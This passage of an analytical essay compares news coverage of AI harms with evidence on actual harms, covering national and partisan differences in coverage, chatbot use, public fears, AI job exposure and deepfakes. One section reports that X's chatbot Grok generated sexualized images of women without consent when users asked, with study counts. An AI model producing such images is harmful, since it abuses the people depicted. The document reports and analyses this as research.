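South African outlets mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm in 44.7% of their articles, and Israeli outlets in 25.2%. Malicious use appeared in about 38% of British and Australian articles and 31% of American ones. Israeli and South African outlets mentioned discrimination most often, which Allaham and colleagues tentatively link to conflict in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid. Privacy was the only category in which the countries didn't differ significantly.

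Some of these national samples come mostly from one newspaper. The Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the 206 South African articles, and The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the 266 Israeli ones. Differences between the two countries' samples could therefore reflect the editorial choices of these two newspapers.

In the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm more often, in 36.7% of their articles compared with 25.7%. The two sides also wrote about different dangers within the same category, as they did with discrimination. On system failures, left-leaning outlets described chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while right-leaning outlets described AI that might wipe out humanity. On human-computer interaction, left-leaning outlets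 wrote about doctors who accept an AI's output without enough scrutiny, and right-leaning outlets wrote about loneliness.

Ideology probably explains much of this, but the groups also differ in the kinds of outlets they include. The right-of-center group had the highest share of articles on socioeconomic harm, at 40.2%, and over 90% of its articles came from the business outlets Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business. About a quarter of the articles in the group furthest to the right came from NewsBusters, a website that exists to criticize liberal bias in the media. Its writers would look for liberal bias in chatbots regardless of their own experience of AI.

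The same researchers also studied a wider sample, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries and uses different categories:

- Societal harm, mostly economic damage and deception, appeared in 50.6% of articles.
- Legal and rights-related harm, mostly privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%.
- "Cognitive" harm, which includes emotional damage, over-reliance and loss of creativity, appeared in 14.2%.
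- Unsafe content, such as sexual abuse material, appeared in 8.3%.
- Existential risk appeared in 7.2%.
- Environmental harm appeared in 1.9%.

The first two categories led in all six world regions. This only weakly confirms the six-country results, because both studies used nearly the same search terms, the same dates and the same language model. The model was also less accurate here, with an average F1 score of 0.60, and the team left out six of its twelve categories because the model identified them too poorly.

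The figure for existential risk is still relevant to Crawford's complaint about affluent men who fear superintelligence. These men may have influenced research or policy, but their fear did not dominate news about AI harms in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

### Do reporters write about their own worries?

Neither set of differences isolates the effect of journalists' own experience. Reporters in Johannesburg and New York also differ in country, employer and audience, and the counts don't include who wrote each article. Testing premise 3 directly would require matching bylines with the reporters' backgrounds.

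*Journalists' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation Risks* (2025) reports a survey of journalists in Spain's Basque Country. Their main worries about AI at work were the difficulty of spotting false content and deepfakes, and the risk of getting wrong information from AI. If reporters elsewhere have the same worries and write about them, news coverage of AI harms should give a lot of space to false information.

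Whether they do depends on the categories. In the six-country count, misinformation ranks fifth of seven, but that category covers accidental falsehoods. Deliberate deception counts as malicious use, which ranks second. Misinformation's low rank therefore may not be evidence against premise 3. A count designed to test the premise would put all AI falsehoods in one category, separate from hacking and weapons.

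Differences in the tone of AI coverage across industries provide more promising evidence. In *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), language models labeled each article's tone and the industries it mentioned. North American coverage of AI was most negative about politics, media, entertainment and law, and more positive about health care, computer chips, retail and finance. Reporters work in the media and deal constantly with politicians and lawyers, so this is roughly the pattern that premise 3 predicts.

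But there are other reasons for it. Between 2022 and 2024, publishers and artists sued AI companies, Hollywood writers and actors went on strike, and several large countries held elections. Reporters would have covered these events even if AI posed no threat to their own jobs. Political news also tends to be negative even when it has nothing to do with AI. A fairer test would compare AI articles with other articles about the same industry. If stories about the media were much more negative when they involved AI, but stories about retail had the same tone either way, reporters' professional self-interest or experience would explain the pattern better than the usual tone of each subject.

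### The influence of news routines

Piper and Pearman compared news about AI with other news across world regions. They collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and added 4,000 articles about other subjects. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. North American articles about other subjects had a 41% chance. North American news was therefore more negative than news elsewhere in general, but slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

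North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message, such as a warning about risk or greed. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because a story about an AI scam is negative because the scam did harm. The comparison with other subjects doesn't have this problem and is good evidence that much of the caution comes from journalistic habit.

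News routines are the standard practices editors and reporters use to decide what counts as a story. Editors want something new, so heart disease gets little coverage. They also prefer an event with a named victim. Several left-leaning outlets reported that police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after face recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. Few of the reporters had ever been arrested, but her case fit these routines because it had a date, a police record and a person who could describe what happened.

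A student who slowly loses the ability to write without a chatbot gives reporters no distinct event to cover. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that loss of skills and addiction are overlooked risks of AI. News routines could explain that neglect even if reporters saw these harms in their own families. Incident databases miss gradual harms for the same reason.

Job loss is also gradual, but it gets a lot of coverage, perhaps because employers announce layoffs with a date and a number. Companies have no reason to announce that their customers are becoming dependent on their products.

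British reporters rely on companies for many of their AI stories and sources. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, and industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. A later Reuters Institute overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concludes that this is still broadly true and that reporters often take companies' claims at face value.

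Other studies find more skepticism. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* analyzes coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from 2020 to 2023, and finds it more critical than earlier researchers had assumed. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found a cautious tone in three leading US newspapers, but a more positive one in articles where only the developers or sellers of an AI tool discussed it. This could be because sources influence coverage, but reporters may also look for critics mainly when a story is already negative.

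The choice of subject also affects the tone of coverage. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examined 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. A third were mainly about company strategy. Articles about companies' plans give managers most of the space, so these results don't conflict with the caution found in general newspapers.

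Reliance on company sources explains the volume of product news better than it explains which harms get covered, though it could have some effect on the choice of harms. Much of the blame for malicious use, the second most common category, falls on criminals and propagandists, so AI companies may discuss it more willingly than people's dependence on their chatbots. A study could test this by counting how often companies were the source for stories in each category.

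The chatbot lawsuits help separate the effect of newsroom routines from that of reporters' personal experience, because they gave reporters named victims and court documents without changing the reporters' own lives. Mengesha and colleagues' figures on suicidal users fit an explanation based on routines, because media reports grew far faster between 2024 and 2025 than the estimated number of harmful conversations. The court cases explain this sudden increase more easily than personal experience does, though reporters with teenagers may have felt these stories more strongly than their colleagues.

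### What people use chatbots for

Demsas argues that the news also misses how most people use AI, and she cites two studies of ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analyzed conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and schoolwork was about as common as paid work. Prominent topics included health in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and current affairs in Nigeria. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed thoughts or feelings grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more.

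The other study, by Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2025), comes from OpenAI and covers about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Demsas reports that 70% of use was unrelated to work, and that work use was more common among educated people in well-paid professions. Practical advice, writing and searches for information account for nearly 78% of use, according to *Brainrot*. Outside researchers can't check the figures because OpenAI released only summary statistics.

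The results depend on whose conversations a study uses. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing them. Writing was the largest topic, at 33% of conversations, and practical advice made up only 15%. At least 57% of the conversations were related to work (calculated from the published shares for each topic). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that WildChat attracts technical users. Their own sample has the opposite problem, because the gig workers they recruited are less likely than adults in general to hold salaried office jobs. Most ChatGPT use is probably personal, but the exact share in any country is uncertain.

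If so, Demsas has a point about coverage. Bad personal advice and emotional dependence fall largely under human-computer interaction, the category that reporters mention least. She also asks whether the advice people get is any good. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used another company's language model to rate the safety of 15,555 health conversations from the same dataset. The median rating was 6 out of 7 in every country, but 21% to 26% of conversations contained at least one reply the model rated unsafe.

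Between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms and existing conditions were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the model also used what the user had revealed in earlier chats. For example, exercise advice that looked harmless could be dangerous for someone with a medical condition.

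These findings show why usage doesn't measure harm. Health made up 7.1% of the Indian conversations, and 21.5% of those were high-risk, so about 15 in every 1,000 conversations were high-risk ones about health. Counting conversations by topic gives those 15 the same weight as 15 translated emails. Even the safety ratings measure risk rather than injury. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't know who followed the advice, or what a person with no doctor nearby would have done without it.

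Usage data also leaves out harm to people who aren't using the AI themselves. For example, face recognition led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest, and a clerk can lose a job to software that only the employer uses. News coverage that matched the uses of ChatGPT would include almost nothing about either case.

### What Americans say they fear

Demsas describes two mainstream worries about AI, that it will take people's jobs and that it will ruin education. A commenter on the essay objected, citing a September 2025 Pew Research Center poll. In the poll, 27% named the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% the effect on the accuracy of information, and only 9% job loss, while education was not on the list.

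Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain their main reason in their own words, and 9% named job loss. That figure doesn't measure how many Americans worry about job loss, because it leaves out anyone who worries about jobs but worries more about something else, such as loneliness. When Pew asked about job loss directly, in a 2025 survey that also covered AI experts, 56% of American adults said they were extremely or very concerned, compared with 25% of the experts. This result fits poorly with the idea that fear of job loss belongs mainly to educated professionals, though people who build AI are an unusual group of professionals and may expect to gain from it.

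The fears people described in their own words don't match news coverage well. The most common fear, about human abilities and connections, is closest to human-computer interaction, which appeared in just 9.3% of articles. This suggests that Americans don't simply repeat what they read. They may have noticed changes in their children or in themselves. But the poll came almost a year after the sample of articles ended, and coverage could have changed by then.

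Public fear is no better than use as a measure of harm. King and colleagues showed in an experiment that news coverage influences what people discuss, so if coverage matches public fear, that may be only because people read the news. If the two differ, the public may have noticed a harm that reporters missed or may be worrying about a small one. People also can't fear something they have never heard of. Few of the Americans in Pew's surveys are likely to know about the face scans at Indian ration centers, and the women who lost their rations were not eligible for the surveys.

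## Coverage of job loss from AI

Fear of job loss is the most direct test of Demsas's claim, because programmers and writers do work that AI can partly do already, and they also produce much of the public discussion of AI. In her essay for The Argument, she reasons roughly as follows:

1. The occupations that produce the discussion, such as software and media, are among those most exposed to AI.
2. Most Americans do other kinds of work.
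3. The country is not losing jobs to AI on a large scale.
4. Programmers and writers are therefore projecting fears about their own careers onto the whole economy.

She thinks this projection explains most of the debate's intensity. But she admits in her footnote that this part of the essay gives her "the greatest pause", since the fear may prove right. That is a large concession, because programmers could be unlike other workers and still be the first to see job losses that later spread.

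### Who is exposed

Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. Demsas takes her figures from a March 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They began with 2023 ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. They counted a task as covered if it also appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude did by itself got full weight, and tasks in which it helped a person got half. They then averaged the tasks in each occupation, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

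Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67%. Computer and mathematical occupations scored only 33% overall, although AI could speed up 94% of their tasks according to the 2023 ratings. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, scored zero. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

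These figures support the first step of Demsas's argument, but customer service staff and data entry keyers, who write few essays about AI, also rank near the top. Programmers' liking for Claude also raises their score. *Who Uses AI* (2026) found that Claude conversations overrepresent well-paid occupations and workers with degrees, and underrepresent occupations with many Black or disabled workers. Exposure scores based on such conversations are least informative about jobs in personal care, kitchens and building maintenance.

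Media work ranks high in data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot as well as from Claude. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used Copilot conversations to score how well AI fits each occupation's work. Media and communication workers scored 0.38, above computer occupations at 0.29.

The number of exposed workers depends heavily on the definition. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counted Americans in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5, using the same 2023 ratings. The total is 5.5 million if only tasks that a chatbot can speed up by itself count, 36.2 million if tasks that need extra software or image recognition count half, and 74.1 million if those tasks count in full. Evidence about AI cannot show which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much unrealized potential should count today.

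Mouchel and colleagues also built their own index, in which seven language models rated each task after reading relevant news and research. The version they adjusted to match Claude use gave the lowest-paid fifth of workers half the average exposure that the 2023 ratings did, but gave the highest-paid fifth only a sixth less. They warn that their news and research sources document AI in office work far better than in physical work. If reporters overlook AI in warehouses, an index that relies on their articles could rate warehouse workers as safe, and that rating would seem to justify the lack of coverage.

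### Programmers, clerks and everyone else

For the second step, Demsas uses federal statistics from May 2024. The most common American occupations were home health and personal care aides, retail salespeople, fast-food and counter workers, general and operations managers, and registered nurses. She doubts that AI could replace many of them without large advances in robotics.

A list of the most common occupations is a poor guide to how many people AI could affect, because the statistics split office work into many separate occupations. Job losses among a minority of workers can also badly damage an economy. In *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism*, Fong (2026) uses an argument much like Demsas's to dispute a labor journalist's fear that AI will make unions irrelevant. Professional occupations employ 25.7% of American wage and salary earners. Fong calculates that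 if 30% of those jobs disappeared, the share of workers in unions would fall only from 10% to 8.9%.

This is a good answer on unions, but the same scenario would eliminate 7.7% of all wage and salary jobs (0.257 × 0.30). The Great Recession raised US unemployment from 5% to 10%. Fong spreads the losses over a decade, which would give people time to find other work. If they found none, a collapse confined to professional jobs would be worse than that recession, even though most Americans would keep their jobs.

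Demsas also complains that the workers who would struggle most after losing a job get less coverage than professionals. Her evidence comes from a Brookings Institution paper, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which scored occupations on workers' savings, age and transferable skills, and on the population density of the areas where they work. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and 86% of them were women.

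Four occupations account for nearly all of the 6.1 million: 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, 965,000 receptionists and 831,000 medical secretaries. Their share of the workforce is highest in state capitals and college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, places few national reporters are likely to know well.

The total is sensitive to the data. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), a book chapter based on 300 occupations instead of 356, puts it at 3.3 million. Neither number is a forecast, because there is always a most exposed quarter, however little AI can do. The scores draw on studies of local layoffs, in which similar jobs remained available elsewhere, so they would be a worse guide if AI eliminated clerical work everywhere at once.

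Even if the news does favor professionals, their numbers might justify it. If all exposed workers are equally likely to lose their jobs, the 6.1 million with poor prospects suffer more in total than the 26.5 million with good prospects only if they lose, on average, over 4.3 times as much. That is possible, because a 60-year-old secretary without savings may never work again, while a lawyer can afford to wait for a good offer. Reporting on clerks might also prevent more harm per article if it led to help for people who can't retrain on their own.

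### The missing count

Nobody appears to have published a count of the occupations that feature in news stories or research about AI and jobs. Demsas's argument depends on such a count, but her essay doesn't contain one, so her statement that professionals get the most coverage is an impression. Many readers will share it, but it could be wrong.

The closest thing to a count of news coverage by job is a study that measures the tone of articles. In *News Sentiment as a Dynamic Predictor of Job Automation Risk*, Bouquet, Sheffi and Kaboli (2026) matched articles from The New York Times and the news agency AFP with the tasks of 873 jobs, then scored each job's exposure from the tone of the matching articles. Judicial law clerks had the highest score and dishwashers the lowest. But the researchers adjusted for the number of articles on each task, so a job that appears in ten articles can get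 the same score as one that appears in a thousand.

Other studies have come close to counting the occupations covered. Piper and Pearman used language models to label industries and could have labeled occupations the same way. *Framing Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, found that effects on society and the economy were the most common subjects. TechEquity's *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing* (2026) examined the data, methods and findings of 28 widely cited studies on job displacement and found significant gaps in the data. A count of the occupations in those studies would be a modest addition to that review.

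Researchers could count news stories by occupation using *ai jobs news articles*, a public dataset of stories collected in June 2025 with 24 search terms. They should compare each occupation's share of stories with its share of exposed workers, not its share of all workers. Otherwise nurses would appear neglected in coverage of a danger that most of them may not face.

If the count showed a tilt toward professionals, projection would be only one possible explanation, because reporters often get their lists of threatened occupations from research. When Fortune (2026) covered the Anthropic study, it named business and finance, management, computing, law and office administration, fields where the study found AI could in theory do most tasks. A tilt in the data that AI companies release can therefore reach the news regardless of how reporters feel about their own careers.

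Alarm about job loss also comes from executives. A media critique on MR Online collects headlines from 2025 about graduates losing work to AI, including a New York Times headline warning of a "job apocalypse". The Times story repeated a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A reporter would have quoted this prediction even if their own job were secure.

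Researchers also have practical reasons for choosing which occupations to study. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, covers 11 occupations chosen because chatbots can save time in them, their official job codes are clear, and they have enough workers to analyze. They include journalists and software developers, but also office clerks and customer support staff.

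### What workers fear

If Demsas is right, fear of losing a job to AI should be much stronger in software and media than elsewhere. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) provide the best data on this in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. They surveyed 25,146 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, and asked for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years.

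The average answer was 20%, with workers who used AI on the job averaging 25% and those who didn't averaging 18%. Only the final round asked this question of people who don't use AI at work, and the survey excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Answers were also widely split, with 53% of non-users and 40% of users putting their risk below 5%.

Even so, 20% is high. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason over the next year at 13%. At that rate, the risk over two years is about 24% (1 − 0.87²), so a 20% risk from AI alone would be most of the total risk that workers normally perceive.

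Among workers of similar background in the same broad occupation, those who used AI for ten more hours a week perceived a 3.2 percentage point higher risk of losing their jobs. Hartley and colleagues think this is because people learn from experience how much of their job the software can do. But people who already feel insecure may also use AI more to try to keep up.

The pattern fits programmers better than writers. Of the more fearful half of AI users, 16.9% used it for programming, compared with 12.8% of the less fearful half. For writing, the shares were 33.9% and 48.5%, so people who write with AI tend to be less afraid. Reporters may be an exception, because writing is their main work rather than a side task.

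Workers outside the professions also fear losing their jobs to AI. Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21%, and those in less exposed ones put it at 16%. Software developers who use AI at work said 26.4%, lawyers 10.9% and cashiers 33.7%, though the cashiers' figure is very rough because the survey included only 23 of them. Demsas could reply that cashiers learned their fear from alarming news written by professionals. Checking that would require a survey that asks people where they get their information.

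### Whether the fears have come true

Hartley and colleagues also compared 85 groups of occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In occupations where exposure predicted ten percentage points more AI use, employers posted 2.7% fewer jobs, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant, and Hartley and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the fears.

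This is weaker evidence against the fears than it seems. The margin of error allows for a rise of up to 0.37 points in the monthly rate, a third of the usual rate of about 1.1%. The job postings end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025, but workers surveyed in March 2026 were predicting what would happen up to March 2028.

The result for job postings also depends on how researchers measure exposure. When Anthropic's scores were used instead of the 2023 ratings, a ten-point increase in predicted AI use was associated with a statistically significant 11% fall in postings. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because companies may be most eager to adopt AI where they are already trying to cut labor costs. They say they cannot tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their own experience.

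Other early studies mostly found small effects, with possible trouble for new workers:

| Study | Data | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US household survey | No significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers; people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a barely significant drop |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and official records to December 2024 | No average effect on chatbot users' pay or hours larger than 2% |
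| Klein Teeselink and Carey | Job postings in 39 countries | 6.1% fewer postings in occupations where AI could automate many tasks |

Tech Xplore's *Study identifies key elements that determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes the third study, by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, and lists basic administration and data entry as examples of affected jobs.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that the number of young workers in exposed occupations was falling in Denmark. The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, which is good evidence against AI as the direct cause up to the end of 2024. The comparison could miss indirect effects, such as a firm without AI hiring fewer graduates because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI.

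American data show a similar fall. Anthropic cites payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment in exposed occupations fell by 6% to 16% among workers aged 22 to 25, mainly because employers hired fewer people. Massenkoff and McCrory found no drop in hiring among workers over 25. They caution that young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different work or gone back to school.

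Demsas and her critics can both find support in these results. Neither Anthropic nor Hartley and colleagues found a significant rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, which is hard to reconcile with a general jobs apocalypse. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate they could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so they would have noticed if unemployment among the most exposed workers had doubled from 3% to 6%. But their figures can leave out graduates who never got a first job, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by previous occupation.

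So far, exposed workers have fared much the same whether or not their professions write about AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbot use on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied, which included journalists, software developers, office clerks and customer support staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects only slightly slower US employment growth between 2024 and 2034 in more exposed occupations, with growth 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of coverage in Anthropic's measure.

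### Biased, early or both

Workers in occupations exposed to AI may recognize early that their own jobs are at risk but overestimate the risk to other jobs, as a programmer would if he wrongly assumed that nurses will lose theirs too. The evidence so far doesn't establish either tendency. Slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations is a tentative sign that the workers' fears were early warnings, but established workers in those occupations have not become unemployed at a clearly higher rate. The survey of fears had no questions about the risk to other occupations.

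Established programmers who feared layoffs may also have been wrong about who would be hurt. If AI is behind the slower hiring, the first losses have fallen on young people who were never hired, and the stories about graduates losing work to AI were closer to the truth than the programmers' fears. Hartley and colleagues asked people about losing a job they already had, so their survey left out many of these young people.

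Hartley and colleagues could test how well workers predicted their own job loss by contacting the same workers again in March 2028. If those who had put their risk at 40% lost their jobs more often than those in the same occupation who had said 5%, workers knew something real about their own risk. If the average prediction was also far above the actual rate of loss, they had overestimated that risk.

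Testing for projection requires a different survey. Researchers could ask programmers, reporters, clerks and nurses to estimate the risk to one another's jobs. If the false consensus effect applies, people who fear for their own jobs should give higher estimates for unrelated jobs. Knowledge of AI could produce the same pattern, so the survey should include people who understand the technology but have secure jobs, such as tenured computer scientists. Pew found that AI experts worry less about job loss than the public does, which suggests that technical knowledge alone doesn't create the fear.

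To find out whether reporters' fears affect the news, researchers could compare coverage before and after a newsroom's staff cuts, as with newsroom unions. If reporters project their own fears onto their coverage, a newsroom should run more stories about writers and other professionals after its own cuts. If the mix of stories changed across all newsrooms at once, for instance after a speech by an AI executive, reporters were probably following the same news.

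## Sexual and political deepfakes

Deepfakes allow a closer comparison than job loss does, because one technology causes two harms with different victims. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Some deepfakes put women into pornography, and others fabricate statements by politicians.

The writer Laura Bates told British MPs that politicians and the media too often treat deepfakes as political disinformation and overlook sexual deepfakes. Her evidence appears in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Misogyny* (2025). Social position could explain such an imbalance, since most machine learning researchers are men and political reporters deal with politicians every day.

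### Who the victims are

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in November 2017 set up a forum for swapping female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Less than two years later, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. On the top five deepfake pornography sites, every person shown was a woman. Nearly all were actresses or musicians, and about a quarter were South Korean singers. In the non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube, 61% of the subjects were men, but only 12% were politicians.

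The team worked for Deeptrace, a company that made detection tools. It searched mostly English-language sites and largely skipped the dark web, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still cited the 96% figure, and Bates applied it to "all deepfake images", although the team had counted only videos. Image generators have since made it easy to produce fake pictures of anyone, including harmless ones of politicians, so the share today could be quite different.

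Tools for making sexual deepfakes still mostly target women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 AI models, each built to imitate a particular person. Together they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers analyzed in detail, 96% imitated women, some of them Instagram users with few followers.

In early 2026, users of X discovered that Grok, the platform's chatbot, would undress women in photographs on request, so people no longer needed to download anything to make such images. Mahr (2026) recounts in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that hundreds of these images spread within days, and that France and India announced investigations. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations in which Grok generated images. In 1,526 of them, or about 3%, a user had probably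 asked for an intimate image without the subject's consent and received one. In 57 of those cases, the users presented themselves as the person depicted. The researchers checked by hand only the conversations their software had flagged, so they would have missed any it overlooked.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. More men (9.4%) than women (6.6%) said someone had digitally altered a picture without permission to show them nude or in a sexual way. These figures include pictures edited without AI. In an earlier study by Umbach and others, only 1.2% of people reported a sexual deepfake of themselves.

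The latest survey, led by RMIT University in Melbourne, covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% had experienced this abuse, which included threats to release AI-generated images. The rate was higher for men (10.2%) than for women (3.8%), but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety.

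Many fake images never reach pornography sites, so men can report more abuse even though those sites show almost only women. Some men may also have been describing pranks. In the ten-country survey, men were more likely to say they were fine with the abuse or found it funny, and one Australian attributed it to army friends having a laugh. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health damage from image-based abuse of all kinds. If that ratio also holds for deepfakes, the RMIT rates would still imply more men than women with damaged mental health (10.2 for men against 3.8 × 1.69 ≈ 6.4 for women). The ten-country rates would imply slightly more women (6.6 × 1.69 ≈ 11.2 for women against 9.4 for men). Neither calculation measures how severe the damage was.

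Both surveys asked adults about events since they turned 18, so they left out schoolgirls. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse images, found 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that girls appeared in 98% of those where analysts recorded age and gender. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) reported that the number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF counts only what its analysts find, but extra searching is unlikely to account for a 260-fold rise.

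The number of victims in schools is less certain. Raza writes that a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in August 2024 reached more than 500 schools and had thousands of victims. That October, the country's education ministry put the year's total at 799 students and 31 teachers. The ministry may have counted only cases that schools reported.

### What reporters and researchers studied

In 2020, Gosse and Burkell, media researchers at Western University in Canada, analyzed how news articles described deepfakes. They found four themes: deepfakes are too easy to make and spread, create false beliefs, undermine politics, and include sexual content made without consent. Mahr, who draws on their work and on a similar analysis, *Whose dystopia is it anyway?* (2021), concludes that the news often put misinformation and democracy ahead of sexual abuse. Ajder and colleagues had the same impression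 in 2019. These are close readings rather than counts, so they can't show how large the imbalance was.

Some reporters stressed the sexual harm from the start. Samantha Cole of Vice's Motherboard broke the story in December 2017, and her colleague Cox wrote in 2019 that deepfakes were still being used for their original purpose, harassing women. Cole's work fits premise 3 and Cox's doesn't, but two reporters are too few to establish a tendency either way.

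Coverage can also make a harm worse. After Cole criticized DeepNude, an app that "undressed" photographs of women, so many people tried to download it that its servers failed within a day. The developers withdrew the app, but other people kept distributing copies.

Suspected political deepfakes got little attention when they appeared outside the West. In Gabon, many people suspected that a video of the president, who had been out of sight for months, was a deepfake. Soldiers who attempted a coup a week later mentioned the video's odd appearance. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, so the suspicion alone had added to the unrest. Ajder and colleagues note that Western media barely covered the case, while American politicians and journalists were debating what deepfakes might do to elections. This contrast fits an explanation based on reporters' country better than one based on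 their gender.

Raza provides the best count of research, covering 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of these, 389 addressed a specific threat:

| Subject of the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video, mainly of public figures | 276 |
| Fake voices | 111 |
| Sexual images of private people | 1 |
| Fakes spread through messaging apps | 1 |
| Fakes in live calls and streams | 0 |

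The first row includes any paper that tests its software on standard collections of celebrities' or paid actors' faces, so it is not a count of research on political deepfakes. A detector trained on these collections might also recognize a pornographic face-swap of an actress. Raza sorted the papers with keyword rules and didn't check the results against a hand-labeled set. Even if every doubtful label were wrong, public-figure video would still make up about half of the papers.

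The count also misses fields that study sexual deepfakes in other ways. Umbach and colleagues presented their survey at a conference on human-computer interaction, a field that Raza's search barely covered. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines the online communities that produce sexual deepfakes, not detection. But research outside computer science has a similar focus on deception. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) points out that deepfake research consists largely of experiments on whether fakes fool people and whether people can spot them.

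Detection software may be the wrong remedy for sexual deepfakes. In 2018, people attacked the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub by circulating a fake pornographic video of her. Few viewers believed it was real, but she still received a torrent of abuse and rape threats, which proving the video fake would not have stopped. A shortage of detection papers on sexual deepfakes could therefore reflect the limits of detection rather than researchers' indifference. Raza replies that detection could still help if it ran on victims' own devices or helped platforms block images before they spread.

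Raza explains the imbalance without mentioning researchers' gender. Ten of the 13 most widely cited test collections contain face-manipulation videos or images, mostly of celebrities and actors, and none contains sexual images of private people. Researchers use these collections because reviewers know them and can compare the results. They can't simply build a public collection of sexual deepfakes, since sharing the images would repeat the abuse, and collecting those of children is illegal. Raza also thinks researchers and funders follow the news, where one fake video of a president gets more coverage than thousands of private cases.

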